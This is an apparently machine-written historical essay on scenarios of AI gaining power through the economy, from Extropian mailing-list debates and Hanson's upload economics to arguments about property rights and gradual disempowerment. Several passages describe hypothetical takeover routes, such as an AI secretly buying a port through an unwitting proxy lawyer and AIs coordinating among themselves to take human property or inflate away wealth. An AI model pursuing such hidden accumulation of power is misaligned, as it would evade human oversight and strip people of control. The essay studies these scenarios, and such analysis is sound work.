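# How scenarios of AI gaining power through the economy changed, from the Extropian mailing lists to gradual disempowerment

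## What it means for AI to take power through the economy, and where the idea was discussed

Since the 1990s a fairly small group of writers has described how artificial intelligence could come to control most of the world's wealth without fighting for it. In these scenarios AI systems trade, earn wages, invest, hire people and run companies, and their wealth gives them power. The discussion began on mailing lists, moved to blogs and later reached academic papers, among them "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), which argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI tries to take it.

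The economic channel is a route to power through trade, wages, investment, ownership or the management of organisations, rather than through force or computer intrusion. Its most extreme outcome is takeover, in which AI systems, not people, decide what happens to most resources, and people cannot reverse it. AI can move some way along this route without taking over, as software that trades a great many shares already does without ruling anyone.

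Suppose an AI runs a trading firm that does well for some years and ends up owning a port. Whether this counts as AI gaining power through the economy depends on the details.

If the AI got the purchase money by breaking into a bank's computers, the case belongs with theft and hacking. The bank never agreed to pay, the law already forbids the break-in, and a court can order the money returned. In the economic channel, every seller accepted the price, and most were probably glad to, so nobody has grounds for complaint. Some cases fit both categories, since an AI might steal its first million and earn the rest honestly.

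If the firm's founder chose the port and used the AI as a very good analyst, then a person controls the port, not the AI. A few people could gather a frightening amount of power this way, but people would still decide what happens to the resources. From outside, however, a founder who is in charge looks the same as one who signs whatever the AI proposes.

If the port only replaces its crane drivers with machines, this is ordinary job loss. The drivers lose their wages, while the shareholders and the city government keep their control and could change course. Job loss alone shifts money and influence from some people to others, but it contributes to several of the scenarios because people who earn nothing have less to bargain with.

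### Five questions to put to a scenario

1. Who acts? It may be one AI, or many, or none in particular, as when thousands of firms each automate a little.
2. Does any AI seek power? Some scenarios need a system with ambitions of its own. In others every system does the job its owner gave it.
3. How long does it take? The answer decides whether people have time to respond, and whether there is a commercial period, meaning years in which AI is widely sold and used before any takeover.
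4. Who holds legal title to the wealth? It could be a human owner, a company, or a proxy: a person or organisation that acts in the physical or legal world on an AI's behalf, knowingly or not.
5. What do people still do? They might work, own shares, buy things, vote, or do none of these.

The port scenario changes greatly depending on the answers. In one version, a single AI wants the port as a step towards a larger goal and gets it within months. The AI cannot sign a deed, so it hires a lawyer who takes instructions by email and has never met the client. The dockers keep working and notice nothing. The danger in this version is a single agent with a hidden plan, and anyone who uncovered the plan early enough could stop it.

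In another scenario, hundreds of trading firms use AI, and none of the systems aims at anything beyond the next quarter's return. Over twenty years the firms buy ports, warehouses and railways. Pension funds hold the shares, so people still legally own everything. But directors who overrule the software lose money and then their jobs, so directors eventually stop overruling it. There is no plan to uncover, and switching off one system would only shift its business to a rival.

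The port might instead belong to an algorithmic entity, a company or similar legal person in which software makes the decisions and no human has effective control. If its suppliers and customers are companies of the same kind, people may have no part in the business. Or people might own the port outright, do no work, and live on the dividends. Their livelihood would then depend on whether the systems that run the port keep honouring their shares.

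### Self-improvement, takeoff and uploads

Disagreement about timing comes largely from different views of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, then uses the improved design to improve itself again. The AI's abilities grow rapidly if each round makes the next one easier, but progress gradually stops if each round is harder than the last.

A hard takeoff, or FOOM, is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, driven by recursive self-improvement. An AI on that path would have little need to spend years in business, though it might trade for a while to pay for equipment. According to the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people would see a slow takeoff coming and could prepare for it, but it would also be muddled and hard to control because it would proceed "along the usual channels".

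An upload, or em (from "emulation"), is a working copy of a human brain run as software. Uploads matter to economics because they can themselves be copied, so one skilled worker could become a million for the price of the computers. People could create uploads by learning how to copy a brain, without first understanding how intelligence works.

### The Extropians and their politics

The Extropians were technological optimists, centred in California, who hoped to overcome human limits, including death. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel traces the group to a magazine that the philosopher Max More and a friend started in 1988 with a run of fifty copies. The email list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post introducing a searchable archive, reproduces a list of notable members, including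 the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The list also includes Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who are known for early work on digital money, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known proponent of hard takeoff.

Most Extropians held strong views about markets. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) made "spontaneous order", order that arises without a planner, one of the group's five principles, and saw the free market as its embodiment. He expected society to evolve away from democracy, feudalism and authoritarianism towards "a polycentric system of distributed power shared among autonomous agents", with the economy coordinating their plans. Goertzel reports that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish government, or nearly all of it.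 The British journalist Jim McClellan (1995) introduced them to Observer readers in *The Tomorrow People*, which led with their wish to live forever and to privatise the oceans and the air.

This outlook made it easy to picture machines as buyers and sellers. Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, a programmer who designed recommendation systems, coined the word "hypereconomics" for an economy in which AI agents make small payments for everything and pay other agents for advice about where to get advice. The same outlook probably made it harder to see that power might collect in markets, because More, in his text, credits markets with decentralising power. Goertzel also noticed that Extropians wrote little about how wealth was supposed to reach everybody else.

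Not every subscriber agreed. In 2000 a member named Paul Hughes protested against the community's "dominating disdain" for the poor. Michael Wiik joked in reply, in *Re: META: Why I'm boycotting Extropy (TM)*, that the poor would have a great time inheriting a planet full of abandoned machinery. A year later another member set up a separate list for "hardcore libertarians with extropian leanings". More (2001), in *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*, objected only to the name, which implied that the Extropy Institute sponsored the list. The new list suggests that the main one had become too politically mixed for some hardcore libertarians.

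### From SL4 to the journals

Yudkowsky was impatient with the Extropians list for a different reason: its members talked but did not build anything. A new list started in April 1999 for people who wanted to hasten the Singularity, which Goertzel describes as the point at which AI first exceeds human intelligence. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list "the original parent" of the new one and sent all discussion of ethics back there. He also openly appealed to "Internet tycoons", because the movement was shorter on money than on talent.

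The next list was SL4, short for Shock Level Four, the top grade on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a future technology is. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, and the founding of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, to July of that year. The surviving messages are consistent with the February date. Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, replied in April to a message another subscriber had sent on 12 March. SL4 had tighter rules than its parent list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. The same message announced that SL4's first live chat would run on the Extropy Institute's server, so the two communities had ties.

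According to a subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, the big topic on the SL4 mailing list was artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. The list was also divided over speed. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Goertzel said he thought the key division was between those who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected true AI to arrive gradually. In a December 2004 thread on the economic impact of AI, a subscriber named Justin Corwin wrote that people who brought up hypothetical investors were really asking what AI is good for. Yudkowsky (2004) warned in his reply, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, that a question people keep pressing can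 take over one's thinking even when it is the wrong question.

Recursive self-improvement stayed controversial there. Matt Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked whether anyone had even a toy simulation in which agents made themselves smarter without an outside test to guide them. Mahoney knew of no working model. The argument in favour was that about ten million bits of genetic information produce a brain able to learn a billion bits, so a mind's design may be simple enough for that mind to understand. The argument against was that an agent that could reliably recognise a more intelligent agent would already have to be that intelligent. In 2026 Adrian Tymes, a veteran of the Extropians list, commented on the new archive that self-improving AI now had "at least technically qualifying examples" in public view.

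Hanson opened the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. One of its earliest lists of contributors, preserved in the *Timeline*, includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Finney alongside academic economists such as Justin Wolfers. Hanson and Yudkowsky held their long debate on takeoff there in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky argued, according to the summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or go FOOM, with almost no chance of improving at anything like the human pace. Their book collecting the debate includes a chapter by Hanson called "Emulations Go Foom", so uploads were part of the debate too. Hanson's predictions about how uploads would affect wages date back to the 1990s.

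In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog, and seeded it with old posts from Overcoming Bias. The same people moved from venue to venue. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, for example, places Dai on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009. Older venues stayed open after newer ones appeared. On the successor to the original Extropians list, Samantha Atkins (2010) was still objecting, in *Hard Takeoff*, that an AI without autonomy would do what its owners told it, and that the owners might not care much about improving it.

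The move into academic print was slow. Two draft papers by Yudkowsky were circulating in June 2006, and Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, sent comments on them to four mailing lists, including SL4 and the Extropians' successor list. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted an issue to the Singularity. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* lists Hanson and Goertzel as contributors alongside established philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. More and Yudkowsky debated AI again in January 2026, with two other Extropians, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a feeling that the same people were discussing the same issues.

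### What the archives keep and what they lack

The public archive of the Extropians list begins on 25 July 1996. That day, More posted the *Principles* because the list had just moved to a new server and messages were starting to appear in an archive. About five years of earlier messages have no public record. Harvey Newstrom, a subscriber, explained in June 1999 that the early list was open only to paying members, that they were not allowed to share its messages with anyone else, and that nobody had archived the first period. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied in capital letters and mentioned the Library of Alexandria.

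The surviving archives are still large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over about eight years, and 256,000 messages when the successor list is included. Tymes puts the gap between the two archives at about a year and a half. Some message dates are also unreliable. *Extropians*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists messages with header dates from July 1996 to February 2036. The Singularitarian list is another gap in the record, because its charter required members to treat any post as semi-confidential unless the author had marked it public.

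All this limits what anyone can say about who thought of an idea first. Some of the ideas are far older than email. In 1863, Samuel Butler was already worrying that machines would displace humans as the dominant beings on the planet. For the rest, a date in the archive shows only that somebody had written the idea down by then. That person may have got it from a 1993 message that no longer exists.

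## Machine workers who outcompete people: the Extropian economics of the 1990s

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) gave the most detailed early account of machines taking over an economy by working in it. It appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine that More had helped to start. Nine years of AI research had given Hanson the impression that writing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks there is. Computers also kept getting cheaper, so uploads might well arrive before any AI as capable as a person. Hanson thanks Finney, Szabo and More for comments on drafts, and credits earlier discussions with other people, many of them on the Extropians list. Those messages predate the public archive, so the public record doesn't show who contributed what.

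### A lawyer who copies herself

Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has no strong feelings about being copied. The original will keep her job and her spouse, while the copy will start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its new brain and body and repay the loan out of its fees.

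The copy can then make the same calculation, as can each later copy. Nobody has to raise them or send them to law school. Copying continues until the wage falls to about the lowest that any one such upload will accept. A few uploads who reason this way are enough to push wages down this far, provided they can't all agree to hold wages up. The number of lawyers goes up, but many of the earlier ones lose their jobs, and copies of one woman now make up a large part of the profession.

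Suppose human contract lawyers earn 50,000 dollars a year, and an upload costs 20,000 a year to run, including hardware, power, loan repayments and whatever she insists on for herself. If the first copy charges 49,000, that leaves 29,000 a year for her or whoever financed her. This profit leads lenders to pay for more copies, and each new copy has to charge slightly less than the others to find work. Copying stops when the wage falls to 20,000, because another copy would earn only what she costs to run.

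Then computers get cheaper, and the cost of running a copy falls to 2,000. At a wage of 20,000, each new copy would earn 18,000 more than she costs, so copying starts again and continues until the wage falls to 2,000.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Yearly running cost | Yearly wage | Lawyers at work | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before uploads | none | $50,000 | 100,000 | $5 billion |
| Early uploads | $20,000 | $20,000 | 400,000 | $8 billion |
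| Cheap uploads | $2,000 | $2,000 | 10 million | $20 billion |

A person can live on 20,000 dollars, though not well in an expensive city. Hardly anyone in a rich country can live on 2,000, so at that wage people have to leave the trade however good they are at it. The last two columns rest on another invented assumption, that clients buy far more legal work as it gets cheaper. If clients had hired only 200,000 lawyers at 20,000 dollars each, total pay would have dropped to 4 billion, though clients would still have got twice the legal work for less money.

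Hanson expected humans to keep some jobs longer than others. Early uploads would have poor bodies or none, so he wrote in a footnote that janitors would have more time than programmers. A million copies of one mind might also have few fresh ideas, which would hurt them in creative work. Their sameness could help in contract law, because a client who had dealt with one copy would know what to expect from the rest.

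### Who gets copied, and who gets rich

Competition also favors uploads who demand less for themselves. Suppose hardware and loan repayments account for 10,000 of the original 20,000 dollars, and the lawyer insists on the other 10,000 for her comforts. A rival who insists on only 500 can keep making copies until the wage falls to 10,500, and before long nearly every contract lawyer is a copy of the rival. Hanson admitted that few people today who would make productive uploads would work at subsistence level. But a few would be enough, and lenders would look for them, since capable people with modest wants are the most likely to repay.

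The same process would change attitudes to death. A copy would sometimes have a small chance of a large payoff, and would otherwise run out of money and lose its brain and body. Some people would refuse those odds, but others would see the loss as like forgetting a party because they had been too drunk, and they would take more such chances and leave more copies. But Hanson didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves for the love of it would eventually lose out to those who did so only when it was profitable, and leisure would survive to the extent that it made workers more productive.

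Hanson was optimistic about everyone else's prospects. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, counting the market value of everything from company shares to uploads' skills. A person who owned a range of assets, including shares in the firms that lent to uploads, would gain more from them than they lost in pay: "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer." Hanson therefore advised readers to buy mutual funds and look for ways to sell part of their future wages.

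For people who had only their labour to sell, Hanson suggested taxing uploads and copies to compensate them. He noted that if each copy counted as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also doubted that politicians would manage it, because political systems had often missed deals that would leave everyone better off. Even if all went well, the descendants of people who didn't copy themselves would be rich but hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

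### Moravec's companies without staff

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also predicted mass retirement, but by a different argument. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) forecast four generations of general-purpose robots, from machines with the brainpower of a reptile after 2000 to machines that reason like people by 2040. He also contributed the essay to the Extropy Institute's first conference, in April 1994.

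In this forecast, robots take over farming and manufacturing, and people move into services until almost everyone works to entertain others. But many of the entertainers' customers today earn their money on farms and in factories, and the robots that replace them would not buy entertainment. Money would pile up in the automated industries while their warehouses filled with goods that nobody could afford.

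Moravec thought people would still receive dividends from automated companies, because a company can replace its workers but, under existing law, its owners remain owners until they sell. He didn't think the majority would accept having to earn a living by selling to a few hereditary shareholders. He expected the majority to vote to tax the automated companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth".

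Existing law lets companies own property and make contracts, and a court can fine or dissolve a company even if it has no people to imprison. Moravec expected tax to be the largest expense of a company without people, and human customers to be its main source of income. These companies would therefore still need people, unlike companies in later scenarios that trade mainly with each other. In Moravec's scenario, voters would keep control by denying robots the vote and having company law built into the companies' software. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he called designing the machines and those laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

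In Moravec's scenario, the companies would build ever better models of human psychology to win customers, and would steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes, so their control looks weaker than Moravec supposed. By the end of the decade, he was at least less sure that humans would have a dignified retirement. A 1999 review of his book *Robot* in *The Futurist* reported his thought that people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

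Moravec expected high taxes on Earth to push companies' research into space. Some divisions would outlive their parent firms and begin to redesign themselves. They would not answer to voters, and laws would matter less to them with each change. Any that fell behind would risk being eaten by their neighbours. "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter," Moravec wrote, though he thought a reputation for decency would be an advantage among such long-lived beings.

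### Bostrom's objection to letting competition decide

Hanson and Moravec both described selection among machines calmly, but Bostrom (2002) counted it among the ways humanity could lose everything worth having. In *Existential Risks*, he placed it under "whimpers", a category of slow endings. He argued that evolution might erode people's core values over a very long time, but that choices made soon could still matter because the process might be impossible to stop once it began.

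Bostrom explained the mechanism in a 2004 essay, "The Future of Human Evolution". In one scenario, uploads who do nothing but work outcompete those who spend some time on friendship, humour or play. In another, uploads replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the job better, until there may be no conscious person left. Output keeps growing in both cases. Bostrom proposed worldwide coordination strong enough to change what competition rewards, whereas More had hoped for order without a planner.

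The disagreement with Hanson is partly about whose preferences count. Hanson argued that an upload who is copied many times prefers many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children, so she does not see her poverty as a loss. But competition selects for uploads with this preference. If it removes everyone who would have objected, the contentment of those who remain is weak evidence that things have gone well.

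Bostrom also described a case in which the competition never starts. Uploads arrive before AI, as Hanson assumed, but one of them recursively improves itself until it is so far ahead that it can stop anyone else from uploading. Hanson's argument depends on many rivals bidding for work, so it fails if a single mind can get that far ahead.

### The argument over speed in September 1998

Members of the Extropians list had already argued over that possibility when they debated the "singularity" described by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In 1993, Vinge had predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and the list then held an open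 debate from 6 to 20 September 1998.

In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), More described the division as one between professions, writing that the belief that superintelligence would change everything at once "comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist". He argued that to change anything, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity. More found this dependence on the economy reassuring, because a machine that has to work through the economy can't move much faster than the economy does.

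On the list, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, disputed the idea that faster thinking means faster progress. He noted that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years without brains getting faster, and had hardly changed over the twentieth century even though computers had become enormously faster. A week later, he proposed measuring a creature's intelligence by the pay its labour commands.

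By 17 September, Hanson thought Yudkowsky was the only person in the discussion willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that he neither knew nor cared about growth in the world economy. He expected particular technologies, above all nanotechnology, to produce a mind with a billion times a human's raw power. He considered comparisons with the printing press or the rise of cities worthless, whichever side they favoured. He also said he couldn't think of a major technologist who knew both versions of the singularity and preferred the slow one.

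Hanson replied the next day that machines already beat people by such margins at arithmetic. He argued that a figure for raw power means little without knowing which problems that power can solve, and that income is the natural measure of this.

Yudkowsky's closest thing to a model was a calculation on his website, which Hanson quoted. It assumed that computer speed doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, the first doubling still takes two years. After that the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed therefore becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the number of people doing hardware research had grown for half a century without shortening the doubling time in proportion, though he didn't have the figures and asked whether anyone on the list did.

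The two sides didn't divide perfectly by profession. Chislenko, a programmer, had written in his comment that he no longer expected any single moment of breakaway, and Hanson had been an AI researcher before turning to economics. Still, the main disagreement was between Yudkowsky, who focused on what a machine could do, and Hanson, who focused on what anyone would pay for it.

### From helping workers to replacing them

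The debate left Hanson wondering what could make growth change so much. By 28 September his best answer was that the supply of workers limits growth, and that uploads or AI would remove the limit. Two days later he announced a formal model on the list, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998).

The later version of the model also explains why machines had mostly raised wages until then. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output:

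Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and education. The exponents α, β and γ set how much each input matters. The wage is αY/L, the value one more worker adds.

Labour in turn is H + U, human workers plus machines able to do a human's job. At first such machines cost too much, so U is zero. As computers get cheaper, output rises while the number of workers stays the same, so wages go up. Once machine workers are worth their price, investors buy more of them until these machines earn no more than ordinary computers do. From then on, human wages fall with the price of computers. They can fall below what a person needs to live on if a machine needs less.

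Hanson chose cautious values: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β and 0.02 for γ, with population growing 1.5% a year and general technology 1%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Growth before and after machine workers is then:

- Before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year
- After: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

Output doubles every sixteen years when people supply the labour and every eighteen months when machines do. The jump comes from labour's weight of 0.25, which shifts from a slowly growing human population to machines that get cheaper every month and that a growing economy can buy in any number.

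A more realistic version ranks all jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers first take the jobs where people's advantage is smallest. Because each job makes the others more valuable, people in the remaining jobs can earn more for a long time as automation advances. But the end of this period may come quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years.

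The model also allows human pay to rise along with the economy if people will always pay for some services because a human provides them, and labour's weight falls only to 0.05 instead of zero. Output still grows fast, doubling every 27 months.

Hanson cited his own projection from past growth, whose median had the world economy shifting to a doubling time of one or two years around 2025. That shift had not happened by 2026, when the economy was still growing by a few per cent a year. In June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had used historical trends to put a shift to fast growth about a century and a half away, so the method never gave a firm date. More would have expected slow growth alongside rapid advances in AI. This combination also supports Yudkowsky's complaint that growth statistics are a poor guide to changes in what machines can do.

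As in 1994, people in the model prosper if they keep a constant share of capital. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines a future in which ordinary people can no longer earn wages. They live far from the ems, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement" paid for by their investments in the em economy. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes this passage in a review for Econlib.

Caplan disagreed with Hanson that these people would be marginalised. If they own most of the wealth, he argued, ems dominate them no more than a company's staff dominates its shareholders. He also doubted that ems would go on respecting that wealth. In the book, the economy doubles every month, and Caplan thought shortages of resources, or even zoning rules, would prevent growth anywhere near that fast. When a reader asked what all those ems would produce, Hanson replied in the comments that they would mostly produce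 the computers, energy, cooling and buildings that ems need to subsist.

### Cheap copies that belong to firms

Hanson's optimistic outcome requires that workers be cheap to copy, that they compete for jobs, that owners keep what they own, and that ownership be wide enough for most people to live on. Whether ownership would stay secure is a separate dispute. Language models, the programs behind today's AI assistants, now provide something like a test of the first two conditions.

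Hanson predicted that uploads would be expensive to create but cheap to copy, and language models have turned out the same way. A trained model is a file, so its developer can run thousands of copies at once, each with everything the original learned. Hanson's footnote about janitors and programmers also looks correct, since language models learned to write code before robots learned to clean an office. Moravec's timetable, which put general-purpose robots in factories and some homes by 2010, looks too early.

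Developers built language models by training them on huge amounts of human writing, not by copying a brain, and the models ended up with uneven skills instead of one person's full range. An upload of a good lawyer could do whatever the lawyer does, while a language model may draft a contract in seconds and still need a person to check it, meet the client and take responsibility. That fits the earlier phase of Hanson's growth model, in which machines do some jobs and make the people in the others more productive, and most wages remain far above the cost of running a model.

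Ownership changes the argument about competition most. Hanson's lawyer decides whether to make a copy, signs for the loan and keeps what is left of her fees. With a language model, the firm that owns it decides how many copies to run and collects the money. The model needs no minimum income, so the wage can fall as low as the cost of running it. Hanson told another of Caplan's readers that ems, too, cost something whether or not anybody pays them.

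How close wages get to that floor depends on competition between the firms. In the invented lawyer example, a human costs 50,000 dollars and a machine costs 2,000. A firm with no rivals could charge 40,000 and keep 38,000, and the human lawyer would have to match 40,000. With several rivals, or with good models that anyone may download and run, the price would fall towards 2,000 plus a share of the training cost. Clients would then keep most of the saving, and the human lawyer would have to match a price near 2,000. Hanson described a version of this in 1994, when he suggested that families of uploads might limit their own numbers to keep prices up.

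Selection also works differently for AI models than for Hanson's uploads. The uploads choose whether to be copied, so selection favours those who find a hard life worth living. Firms make such choices for AI models. Developers shape a model's behaviour in training, and customers decide which models earn enough to continue. Bostrom's worry still applies, because what sells may not be what people value on reflection, but a government can regulate the firms.

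Hanson's scenario differs most from today's AI in who grows rich. His uploads are people who earn, borrow and own, so wealth can pass directly to machine minds, whereas a language model's earnings go to a company and its shareholders. Hanson had also considered AI arriving before uploads, and compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work. That comparison assumes each person owns the workers, but most people today rent AI from a handful of firms and may hold no shares in them. The fourth premise, wide ownership, therefore matters more than it did in 1994.

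For AI itself to gain power this way, it would have to end up directing the firms that own it. One of Caplan's readers assumed that humans would control the ems from the beginning. Hanson replied that control isn't always so easy, and told the reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies.

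## Would property rights protect people who no longer work?

Hanson's 1994 advice to buy mutual funds and stop working assumes that the law will keep protecting shareholders who have nothing else to offer. The usual argument for this is that people start out owning the land, buildings and companies, even if machines do all the work. The machines also need contracts, courts and secure property to deal with one another. If they took what people own, each machine would see that ownership can end suddenly, and would invest and trade less. So they would leave people's property alone, and people would live on the returns.

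Property rights would protect only people who own something. On Econlib in 2011, Caplan summed up the future as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning plenty for humans, as the economist Julian Simon predicted, and bare subsistence for machines. The journalist Matt Yglesias replied, accurately for anyone without savings, that the slogan really meant plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. He took this as an argument for socialism.

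### Hanson's case for law over values

Hanson was already defending the legal part of the argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, he wrote that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate, and that a society of them might spend more on policing but a global economy could survive. One commenter was uneasy that Hanson expected self-modifying AIs to keep their human creators' property law.

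In 2009, Hanson asked a class of law and economics students what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a workshop that year cared most that robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point, and compared the choice to moving abroad. An emigrant wants a country where people will pay for her skills, sell her good things cheaply and not rob her, and she hardly cares how they answer a survey about values. If she is retiring, she cares less about the market for her skills but still doesn't want to be robbed. Hanson expected people to be in the retiree's position once robots were vastly more capable. He thought people would be safe if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves.

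*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that trade with the world economy, though good, is too little to settle for, because a world economy devoted above all to pleasing you would be far better.

The philosopher David Chalmers had described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI had benign values, and that every system it went on to build would have them too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thought that even attempting this would require very strict controls on everyone. He proposed strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts instead. Older generations would save for themselves and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Their descendants would hesitate to break these contracts, because doing so might make other contracts break down too. Hanson admitted that this would not work in every scenario.

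A commenter on that post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires, with ten billion humans unable to outvote them. The AIs would subsidise everyone who already needed oxygen and charge newcomers the market rate. The commenter added that "a little bit of hyperinflation" could wipe out inherited wealth. In both cases the AIs honour every contract, so the fear of unravelling contract law would not deter them. Even if Hanson's proposal protects people from theft, they remain exposed to whoever sets taxes and issues money.

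### Rules that leave people out

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a fuller version of Yudkowsky's side of the argument. It first questions whether there will be a society of AIs at all, since one system might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several might merge. It then argues that even if there are many AIs and they want property law, they can agree to respect one another's belongings and still take ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from a hen without anyone concluding that he steals from other people.

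The supplement gives a technical reason why AIs might trust one another after such a theft. People can't look inside a stranger's head, so they judge the stranger partly by how he or she has treated others. AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can check their honesty. Two of them could also build a third that both trust to represent them. People couldn't join this arrangement because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

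Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property, and all the big decisions, to mice. Nobody can say when or how the arrangement would end, but few people would expect the mice to stay in charge. The comparison exaggerates people's weakness, since they can hire lawyers and notice fraud, but it does show that a legal title gives little protection to an owner who can't understand, use or defend it.

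### Losing ground without theft

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people could lose their position even if everyone obeys the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats were best placed to own the new economy. Within one or two centuries they had little or no power, and in many countries they lost it peacefully.

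Most of the new wealth took forms that had hardly existed before, and it went mainly to newcomers. A duke could in principle have mortgaged his estate and bought a share of every factory, as an index fund buys shares in every large company today. But an index fund doesn't include most start-ups, and a firm that grows fast enough can expand out of its own profits, so outsiders never get a chance to buy in. Landlords also didn't know what a factory would earn on a given site, so they couldn't set a rent that took all the gain. For the same reason, Millidge expects independent AIs to keep some of what they produce, even if people own all the capital at the start.

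These losses compound. If the old owners keep 99% of their share in each generation of growth, they still have half of it after 69 generations, but if they keep 50%, they have less than 1% of it after seven. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value.

The same thing can happen through a difference in growth rates. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital, which grows by 20% a year, while AIs control the other 1%, which grows by 30%. The two holdings are equal after t years, when:

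99 × 1.2^t = 1 × 1.3^t

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.3 ÷ 1.2) = 4.595 ÷ 0.080 ≈ 57 years

Nobody has stolen anything, and people are more than 30,000 times richer than when they started. After another 57 years they hold only 1%. The timing depends heavily on the gap between the two rates:

| Yearly growth of AI-controlled capital (people's capital grows 20%) | Years until the two are equal |
|---|---|
| 20% | never |
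| 21% | 554 |
| 22% | 278 |
| 25% | 113 |
| 30% | 57 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 60% | 16 |

The starting share matters much less. If people started with 99.9% of capital instead of 99%, they would stay ahead for 86 years instead of 57. If they started with 90%, they would stay ahead for 27 years.

People could try to close the gap by buying the same investments as the AIs, but they also have to live on those investments. If both sides earn 30% and people spend one thirteenth of their wealth each year, their capital grows by only 20%, and they are back to 57 years. An AI has running costs too, but its 30% is what it earns after paying them. To keep their share from shrinking, people would have to spend no more of their wealth, proportionally, than the AIs do, which is hard for anyone with no other income.

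The figures are illustrative, since nothing can grow by 30% a year for a century without running into physical limits. The aristocracy is also an imperfect precedent for disaster, because most aristocrats lost their influence without going hungry. Millidge expects people to live much better than now during this decline. That would be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure basic needs, which would happen only if something they need became too expensive.

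### The price of land and energy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz model an economy in which machines can replace workers completely. If investors can produce more of everything else that production needs, wages may hold steady, because capital grows along with the machine workforce. But if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, its scarcity eventually limits growth. Real wages then fall, and the owners of the scarce resource take the gains. Land and energy are the resources most likely to play this role.

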